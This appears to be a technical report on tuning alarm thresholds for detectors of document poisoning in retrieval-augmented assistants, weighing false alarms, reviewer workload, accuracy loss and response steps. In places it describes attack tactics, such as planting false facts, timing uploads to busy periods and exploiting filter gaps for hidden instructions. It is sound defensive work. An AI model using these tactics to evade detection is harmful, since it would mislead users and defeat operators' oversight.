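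Reviewers also make mistakes. In Qian's human study, they rejected 7.3% of harmless documents and 14.7% of fluent planted ones. At those rates, reviewers checking 10,000 harmless documents and ten planted ones would reject about 730 of the harmless documents and find only one or two of the planted ones. The true rates could differ, since the study was small and no gate had selected its documents beforehand.

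No published study appears to have measured the review workload for a RAG detector. The closest evidence comes from security operations centres, which review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Yang and colleagues examined 115.6 million network alerts that one such centre, at a US supercomputing facility, received between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine staff and got 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Even on the quietest days, each person would have had one alert every 11 seconds of an eight-hour shift, although software handled some of the alerts automatically from 2020.

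Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks. One attack in 2021 produced about 1,100 alerts, so there were far fewer separate attacks than correct alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from the network alerts, so a large volume of alarms doesn't guarantee high recall.

About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found in *99% False Positives* that security staff attributed most of their false alarms to such events. A natural hub causes much the same kind of false alarm. The detector correctly measures a high hub rate, so a more accurate count wouldn't prevent the alarm.

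Ranking alerts can save some of the work. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in a week from one security tool at one company, all triggered by six rules. They scored each alert by its severity, how rare and irregular it was, and the number and variety of alerts affecting the same machine or user.

Across eight datasets, the ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. At an AUROC of 0.92, a list of about 15,000 alerts would still have an average of 1,200 false ones above a real one.

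### When staff stop responding

Axelsson argued that staff would learn to ignore an unreliable alarm even if they had time to investigate every alert. He assumed that people can tolerate at most 50% of alarms being false. He based that figure on research in industrial settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested the effect on 51 people, many of them students. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. In one group 25 of the alarms were real, and in the other seven were. Median recall was similar, at 83% and 86%, but the group with more false alarms took 40% longer and had a median precision of 33%, compared with 80% for the other group.

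The lower base rate explains much of that difference in precision. The first group escalated roughly 21% of its false alarms. If the second group had escalated the same share, its precision would still have been only about 40%. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly.

The experiment lasted under an hour, so it could not measure the effect of months of false alarms. Its highest share of false alarms, 86%, was also well below the 99.9% in the example with ten planted documents. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. It also cites evidence that people who can't verify an alarm tend either to accept all alarms or to ignore them all. Reviewers could have the same problem with a fluent document whose claims they can't check.

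*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of a working security operations centre judged real alarms. They made the right decision in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. If a shop's reviewers had the same difficulty, they might reject a colleague's page without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

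Alerts that nobody reviews also reduce the recall of the whole process. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) uses the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Suppose a detector flags 90% of planted documents but reviewers never get to 40% of its alerts. If they choose alerts at random, they examine 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the planted documents. Yang and colleagues mention the data breach at the retailer Target, where staff failed to act on warnings.

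Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson cites a 1948 source that advises burglars to tamper with an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could likewise upload poisoned documents to the shop's collection during the Christmas sale, when the operator expects false alarms.

Exceptions added to stop false alarms create another weakness. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of security detection rules. If the shop permanently exempted its contact page from hub checks, an attacker who gained access to the page could change it without triggering those checks. The operator could reduce this risk by exempting only one version of the page, so that any edit to its text ends the exemption.

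### Lower accuracy without an attack

A filter that removes documents automatically needs no reviewers, but its mistakes can make answers worse. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much worse. On Natural Questions, the Phantom attack failed because the undefended system never retrieved the text the attack had planted. The results with a defence switched on are therefore close to what they would be without an attack.

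| Defence | Correct answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 |
| InstructRAG | 98 | 0 |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 4 |
| Vector-length filter | 96 | 3 |
| AstuteRAG | 95 | 0 |
| RobustRAG | 84 | 14 |
| TrustRAG | 82 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 69 | 30 |

TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, lost 17 percentage points. For the shop, that would mean about 340 more bad answers a day. The system almost never refused to answer, so most of these would be wrong answers.

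TrustRAG was also one of the most effective defences in the benchmark. Against one targeted attack it raised accuracy from 27% to 68%, and against another from 1% to 72%. Let a be the share of all queries that an attack affects. With these results, leaving TrustRAG on permanently improves average accuracy only if

a × gain > (1 − a) × 17

where the gain is 41 points for one attack and 71 for the other. The attack would have to affect more than 29% or 19% of all queries, respectively. An attack on half of the shop's queries for one month a year would affect only about 4% of the yearly total.

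This calculation treats a planted falsehood and an ordinary mistake as equally harmful, so it may underestimate the value of the defence. An operator could also avoid most of the loss by switching TrustRAG on only when there are other signs of an attack.

A filter aimed at one sign of poisoning can reduce accuracy much less. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested a filter for documents that repeat the user's question almost word for word, as some planted documents do. Without an attack, accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and fell by about 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO. *CamoDocs* argues that harmless documents rarely contain a user's exact question. But help pages often do, because they list common questions as headings, so the shop could lose more accuracy.

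The loss also depends on calibration. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a detector called DRS had false positive rates of 3.5% on medical text, 9.4% on financial text, 12.8% on legal text and 15.4% on Natural Questions. An earlier, faulty version had rates of 94.5%, 66.9%, 51.7% and 98.5% on the same collections. It used only 199 clean documents to calibrate a detector with 384-dimensional embeddings, and set the threshold under conditions that didn't match the deployed detector. An operator who made the same mistakes would remove most of the harmless documents, but could catch the problem before deployment by testing the detector on clean documents not used for calibration.

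### Delays and computing costs

Some defences slow down every answer, even when they flag nothing. RobustRAG has the language model answer separately from each retrieved document and then combines the results. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that each iteration took 10.8 seconds and cost $1.56. The paper's own defence, RAGDefender, took 0.76 seconds and cost less than one cent. If an iteration is one question, RobustRAG would cost the shop about $3,100 a day.

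*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) argues that generating several answers per question is usually impractical in real systems. Its two defences instead work during retrieval, using the smaller embedding model. RAGMask hides one short stretch of a document at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the question drops. For 20 documents of 100 tokens each, hiding five tokens at a time requires 400 extra embeddings per question, though the system can compute them in parallel.

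RAGPart does more of its work in advance. It splits each document into fragments and stores an average vector for every combination of a chosen number of fragments. With five fragments in groups of three, each document needs ten vectors. The shop could easily store 10,000 vectors for its 1,000 pages, but an index of one million documents would need ten million. Each question would also require ten searches, and the system would have to combine their results.

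## How alarm thresholds are set in production

Operators rarely have examples of real attacks, so they mostly set a detector's alarm threshold from harmless data. They can also base it on how many alarms their reviewers have time to check, or on how much harm a false alarm and a missed attack would each do.

### A quantile of clean data

The simplest method is to score n items that the operator believes are harmless and choose a threshold t that only a share α of them exceed:

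(number of clean scores above t) / n ≤ α

Suppose the shop scores 1,000 clean pages, and only ten of them score above 20:

20.5, 21, 21.5, 22, 23, 24, 25, 27, 30, 36

For a false positive rate of 1%, the shop would flag any page that scores above 20. For 0.1%, it would flag any page that scores above 30, because one page in 1,000 scores higher than that.

This assumes that new harmless pages will score like the old ones. It also takes a lot of clean data, since the 0.1% threshold here depends on only two pages. Pathak and Sharma calibrated their admission gate to a 1% false-alarm rate on 5,000 documents, about 50 of which would have exceeded the threshold. Even with that many, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3% by chance.

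The clean documents must also be scored the same way as new ones. Pathak and Sharma took their clean documents from the index, where some already held top-ten places for sentinel queries. To count as a top-ten result, a document must exceed the similarity of the one in tenth place. A document already in tenth place can't exceed its own similarity, so its hub score would be too low. They therefore scored each document as if it were not yet in the index. Otherwise, the threshold would have been too low and the gate would have held back more than 1% of new documents.

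Hub scores rise in steps of one sentinel, so many documents can have exactly the threshold score. The gate admits these documents in the text of the paper but holds them back in the paper's algorithm. With a threshold of about four sentinels, which rule is used could noticeably change the false positive rate.

### Ranking a new score among clean ones

A conformal p-value shows how a new score s ranks among n clean ones:

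p = (1 + number of clean scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If a new page scores 28, two clean pages score higher, so p is 3/1,001, or about 0.3%. The operator raises an alarm when p is α or less.

This way of setting the threshold keeps the false positive rate, averaged over all the clean sets the operator might have drawn, at or below α for any distribution of scores. The only assumption is that the new harmless item and the clean ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new product range or embedding model can break that assumption.

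The conformal rule is slightly stricter than the plain quantile. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, a new page must score above 36, higher than all 1,000 clean pages. The quantile method set the threshold at 30, the second-highest clean score. A new harmless page has a 2 in 1,001 chance of scoring above that, so the expected false positive rate is about 0.2%, twice the target.

With n clean pages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false alarm rate of 0.01% therefore needs at least 9,999 clean pages, because with fewer the alarm could never go off.

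### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

Extreme value methods estimate how rare a score is even if it lies beyond all the clean data. The operator picks a high level u and fits a curve to the m clean scores above it. For many kinds of data, these scores roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives

P(score > s) ≈ (m/n) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how spread out the high scores are, and ξ sets how quickly they become rarer. When ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially and the threshold is

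t = u + σ ln(m/(nα))

The shop's ten highest scores exceed 20 by an average of 5, so σ is 5 when u = 20 and ξ = 0. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 20 + 5 ln 10, or 31.5. For 0.01%, it is 20 + 5 ln 100, or 43.0. The table compares the methods on the same 1,000 pages and adds a heavier tail with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 4, which has the same average excess.

| Method | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for 0.01% |
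|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 30 | Too few pages |
| Conformal p-value | 36 | Too few pages |
| Exponential tail (ξ = 0) | 31.5 | 43.0 |
| Heavier tail (ξ = 0.2) | 31.7 | 50.2 |

The two tails are nearly the same within the range of the data but differ by seven points beyond it, and ten scores are too few to show which is right.

Fitting the wrong tail to clean scores can set the alarm threshold too high. In Cisco's scan of one million clean web passages, one passage in 100 scored above 2.3 and one in 1,000 above 5.0. An exponential tail through those two points predicts about 14 passages above 10, but Habler and colleagues found none. An operator who used that tail to allow ten false alarms per scan would set the threshold at 10.4. A tail with shape parameter ξ = −0.2 fits the same two points but ends at 9.6, which agrees better with the scan. With that tail, the operator would set the threshold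 at 7.8 and catch a planted document that scored 9, which the higher threshold would miss.

### A fixed alert budget

An operator can also set the threshold based on the available review time. If reviewers can open B of N scored items, the threshold is the B-th highest score. For the shop's 1,000 clean pages, the threshold is 24 if reviewers can open five.

Flagging the B highest-scoring of N documents for review keeps the workload fixed and makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. But it doesn't control the false positive rate, which is about B/N when attacks are rare. Cisco's scanner has the same weakness because it rates the top 1% of documents as high risk. An operator who also reviewed the next 1%, which the scanner rates as medium risk, would have to open twice as many harmless documents.

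The shop could combine a budget with a threshold from clean data by reviewing at most five pages a day, and only those that score above 30. On most days, few or no pages would qualify. If 40 pages exceeded the threshold in one day, that number would be a reason to investigate, even though reviewers could open only five.

### Choosing the time between false alarms

For a check that runs on a schedule, an operator may find it easier to decide how often a false alarm is acceptable than to choose a percentage. If each check has a probability α of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the average time between false alarms is

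T = Δ/α

where Δ is the time between checks. For the shop's refusal chart, which causes a false alarm in about one half-day window in 400, T is 200 days.

Suppose the shop wants no more than one false alarm every five years. That period has 3,650 windows, so α can be at most 1/3,650. With a normal refusal rate of 4%, the alarm threshold should then be 6.4% instead of 5.9%.

The new limit produces fewer false alarms but detects attacks more slowly. If an attack made the assistant refuse an extra 2% of questions, the alarm would take just under two days on average to go off, compared with about one day under the old limit.

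The formula doesn't apply to a CUSUM, because each running sum includes the previous one. The operator can instead simulate harmless data and adjust the limit until false alarms are as rare as desired. Both approaches assume that normal behaviour stays the same.

### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Let p be the probability of an attack given the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the harm that an alarm would prevent during an attack. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

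p/(1 − p) > F/M

The left side is the odds of an attack. If a false alarm costs the shop $50 to investigate, and an alarm during an attack prevents $5,000 of harm, the operator should raise an alarm when those odds exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

To find the odds, the operator multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio:

L = P(score | attack) / P(score | no attack)

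If the shop expects one day of attack every ten years, the odds of an attack on an average day are 1 to 3,649. To justify an alarm, the day's score must be about 36.5 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day (3,649/100).

The same costs show whether a detector is worth using. A daily check with recall r saves more than it costs if its false positive rate is below

r × (odds before the evidence) × M/F

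At 50% recall, the limit is 0.5 × 100/3,649, or about 1.4%. A check with a higher rate would cost more in investigations than it saved.

These results depend on the base rate of attacks, which is unknown. If broad attacks happened once a century, a score would have to be 365 times as likely during an attack as without one to justify an alarm. The likelihood ratio also depends on the type of attack, and a ratio measured on strings of broken words would greatly overstate the evidence against a fluent document. An operator can still set the false positive rate from clean data and use the cost rule to check whether the resulting workload makes sense.

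### Several detectors or many customers

Each extra detector adds false alarms. If the shop runs 20 independent checks a day at a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

or about 66 days a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable daily rate by the number of checks. At 0.05% per check, the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 1%, even if the checks are related. Each check then needs stronger evidence, so more of the weaker attacks go undetected.

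The operator can instead combine the scores and set a single threshold for the total. Cisco's scanner does this with default weights of 1.0 for retrieval counts, 0.5 for hubs within one subject, 0.5 for matches across media such as text and images, 0.3 for spread across topics and 0.2 for stability. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a document with 0.9 for counts, 0.8 for spread and 0.5 for stability gets a total of

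0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.24

A document that stands out only for its stability can't score above 0.2, however extreme it is. The weights therefore determine which attacks the scanner can miss.

A company that runs assistants for 1,000 customers and tests each one once a day at a false alarm rate of 1% would get ten false alarms a day on average. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm to 10%, it could use a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the rate to 0.01% per customer. With conformal p-values, that would require 9,999 days of clean data for each customer, or about 27 years. The company could pool data from several customers, but what is normal for a shop may not be normal for a hospital.

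The Benjamini-Hochberg method misses fewer attacks because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p_i ≤ i × q/m

and raises alarms for the first i customers. With 1,000 customers and q = 10%, the limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.00004, 0.00015, 0.00028 and 0.0009, and all later ones exceed their limits. The method raises three alarms, while Bonferroni would raise only the first. If the tests are independent, at most 10% of alarms will be false on average, counting a day without alarms as zero. On a day without any attack, every alarm is false, but there is at most a 10% chance of getting one.

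Neither correction helps when one harmless change affects every customer. If the company replaces its embedding model, hundreds of customers' detectors may go off at once. Simultaneous alarms can also mean that someone has poisoned a web source the customers share, so the operator should look for what the affected systems have in common.

### What the cloud providers' answer scores measure

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer tools that check an answer against its source documents. These tools have score thresholds, but the thresholds don't work as poisoning alarms, because an answer that repeats a planted document is fully supported by its source.

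AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI models on Amazon's cloud service. One measures whether the source supports the answer, and the other measures whether the answer is relevant to the question. The operator sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. In the AWS example, both minimums are 0.7, and the filter blocks any answer that scores lower on either.

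AWS calls 0.7 a reasonable starting threshold for conversational answers and answers that involve reasoning, but only on the Standard version of the check. The default version, Classic, is stricter and gives lower scores even for friendly phrases and reasonable inferences. AWS therefore advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before changing versions. If an operator updates a filter and leaves out the version setting, the filter reverts to Classic, and the same threshold could then block more good answers.

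The filter's setup also affects protection against hidden instructions. When an operator uses the service to check text separately from running a model, text marked only as a source skips the other filters, including the one for prompt attacks. To check retrieved documents for such attacks, the operator must also mark them as content to guard.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a support score from 0 to 1 that roughly equals the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. The check treats each sentence as one claim. In one of Google's examples, a two-sentence answer whose second sentence names the wrong actor scores 0.54. One unsupported sentence in ten would presumably leave the score near 0.9. A single threshold would therefore be much stricter for short answers than for long ones.

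Google's documented default of 0.6 is the minimum confidence required to cite a source for a claim. A higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. An operator who wants an alarm for low support scores has to choose a separate threshold.

The check described in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a fast mode that classifies an answer as grounded or ungrounded. The service also returns the share of the text that is ungrounded, from 0 to 1, according to *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, Microsoft's Chinese-language guide to it.

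Microsoft also offers a correction feature that rewrites an answer to match its sources. In one example, it changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane, the name in the source. If the shop's assistant correctly answered that customers have 30 days to return shoes, the feature could change 30 days to 3 if the only retrieved page was a planted one with the false figure.

The three companies give no false positive rates in these guides, so an operator can't tell from them how many good answers a setting would block.

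### Filters for harmful content and hidden instructions

Microsoft applies a separate set of default filters to the text models in its Azure OpenAI service. They rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in text as safe, low, medium or high, and the default threshold is medium. A false return period would pass all of these filters because it contains none of that content.

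The default filters also check for users trying to override the model's instructions, but none is listed for instructions hidden in documents. An early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* lists such a filter as an option that is off by default. If turned on, it might catch planted documents that tell the model to refuse every question, but its stated purpose doesn't cover false facts in ordinary prose.

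### Defaults in drift-monitoring tools

General monitoring tools compare new data with old, so they are closer to the detectors an operator would need against a broad attack. Some leave the threshold entirely to the user. In Google's service for monitoring deployed models, a feature triggers no alert unless it has a non-zero threshold, according to Google Cloud's *ThresholdConfig*. The default alert thresholds in Google Cloud's Python library are "None".

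For categorical data, Google's tool measures distance as the largest change in any category's share. Suppose an attack makes the assistant refuse 10% of all questions, raising the shop's refusal rate from 4% to 13.6%. The distance is then 0.096, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss the attack.

Evidently AI's monitoring software checks embeddings for changes by default by training a classifier to distinguish new data from old. For more than 1,000 items, it reports a change when the classifier's AUROC is above 0.55. For smaller samples, the threshold is the 95th percentile of a random classifier's scores, which gives a false positive rate of about 5%. The software uses the same thresholds for raw text.

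The default of 0.55 limits how small an attack the tool can detect. Suppose a share f of the new items differs so clearly from the old ones that the classifier recognises every one, and the rest haven't changed. Then

AUROC = f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.5 + f/2

For the AUROC to exceed 0.55, f must be above 10%. If the shop compared the embeddings of retrieved documents, planted ones would have to fill more than a tenth of all the places in its search results. If it compared the whole collection before and after an attack, they would have to make up more than a tenth of it. The 50 passages of the 2023 attack would have no visible effect on a collection of 2.7 million. Sampling noise could occasionally push the AUROC above 0.55, but that would not reliably reveal an attack.

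Another option in Evidently AI's older documentation compares each number in the embedding separately and reports a change if more than 20% of them have drifted. For tables of data, Evidently AI reports a change in the whole dataset only if at least half of the columns have drifted. If the shop logged six measures and an attack affected only refusals and complaints, it would report no overall change. The operator would have to check each column or set a lower limit to catch the attack.

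Seldon's *Drift Detection* uses a statistical test to detect a change and reports one when the p-value is at or below a threshold, α. If the test's assumptions hold, α is the false positive rate of each test.

### Why each response needs its own threshold

When an alarm fires, the operator can record the event, ask someone to review it, rank suspicious documents lower in the search results or quarantine them. More drastic responses are to restore an earlier version of the index or stop the assistant from answering.

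Habler and colleagues suggest lowering a flagged document's rank by subtracting a penalty from its similarity score. For example, the shop's five best pages for a question might score 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52, and a planted page 0.70. A penalty of 0.1 only moves the planted page from first place to second, so the model still receives it. A penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.50 and removes it from the top five.

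The same 0.2 penalty does less damage to a useful page than quarantine would. If the shop's contact page scores 0.80 for a question about its phone number and the next page scores 0.55, the contact page still comes first after the penalty lowers its score to 0.60. It would drop out of the results only for questions it matched less well. A planted page written for one question could also survive the penalty, because it would match that question closely.

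The cost rule gives each step its own threshold. An operator should move to a stronger response when the odds of an attack exceed

(extra cost if there is no attack) / (extra harm prevented if there is one)

The table applies this to an alarm after a day of uploads. The costs are invented, and each row includes the steps above it. The last column shows how many times as likely the evidence must be during an attack as on an ordinary day, using the earlier assumption of one day of attack every ten years.

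| Response | Cost without an attack | Harm prevented during an attack | Minimum probability of an attack | Minimum likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| Review the day's uploads | $50 | $5,000 | 1% | 36 |
| Lower them in rank | $100 | $7,000 | 2.4% | 91 |
| Quarantine them | $250 | $9,000 | 7% | 274 |
| Restore yesterday's index | $1,250 | $12,000 | 25% | 1,216 |
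| Switch the assistant off | $9,250 | $14,000 | 80% | 14,596 |

Going from quarantine to restoring the index, for example, costs an extra $1,000 if the alarm is false and prevents an extra $3,000 of harm if it is real. Restoring is therefore worthwhile only when the odds of poisoning exceed 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

A statistical alarm alone will seldom justify the last two steps. If a reviewer then finds 30 uploaded pages that all give the same false return period, an attack becomes far more likely, and restoring the index may be sensible. An operator can therefore automate the minor, reversible steps and leave the disruptive ones to a person. If the alarm could switch the assistant off automatically, an attacker could shut it down with any upload strange enough to trigger the alarm.

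Restoring an old index also removes every harmless update made since, and it works only if the saved copy is older than the attack. The operator needs to keep copies from several dates, because a slow attack may have started weeks before anyone noticed.

AWS warns that if a system shows its answer while the model is still writing, users may receive an irrelevant response before the check marks it as irrelevant. To block such answers reliably, an operator has to wait for the full text before showing it, which makes the assistant feel slower.

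### Trials without enforcement

Before letting a detector block or remove anything, the operator can run it on live traffic and only record what it would have done. The AWS grounding check has a setting that reports detections without acting on them, and Microsoft offers a similar mode for some of its optional filters.

It is better to log the score itself than just whether it passed the threshold, because a single trial then gives the false positive rate at every threshold. Suppose the shop logs 28,000 grounding scores over two weeks without an attack:

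| Threshold | Answers below it | Share of answers | Answers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 420 | 1.5% | 30 |
| 0.9 | 2,800 | 10% | 200 |

A threshold of 0.7, which AWS suggests as a starting point, is too high for the shop if it can accept only ten blocked answers a day.

Someone still has to read a sample of the flagged answers, because an attack might already be under way. Some may also be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as an invented detail. The check is right to flag these as unsupported, but they are false alarms for an operator looking for poisoning, so the same trial can give two different false positive rates.

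The length of the trial limits how low a false-alarm rate the shop can confirm. If n independent harmless items cause no false alarms, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that an answer filter has a rate below 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 answers without a false alarm, which takes a day and a half. To show that its refusal chart raises at most one false alarm every five years, it would need 10,950 half-day windows without one, which takes 15 years. The shop can't wait that long, so it has to rely on the calculated rate and replay old logs to look for obvious errors.

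A short trial also misses seasonal changes. A filter that the shop tested in October could behave quite differently in December, so the operator might use it only to select items for review until the Christmas season is over, and then let it block answers.

The operator can estimate recall only if the trial includes known attacks. One way is to add poisoned documents to a private copy of the index, run the same detector on that copy and count how many of them the detector flags at each threshold. Testing several kinds of attack, including fluent documents and groups of narrowly targeted ones, would show which kinds the detector would miss at a threshold with few false alarms.
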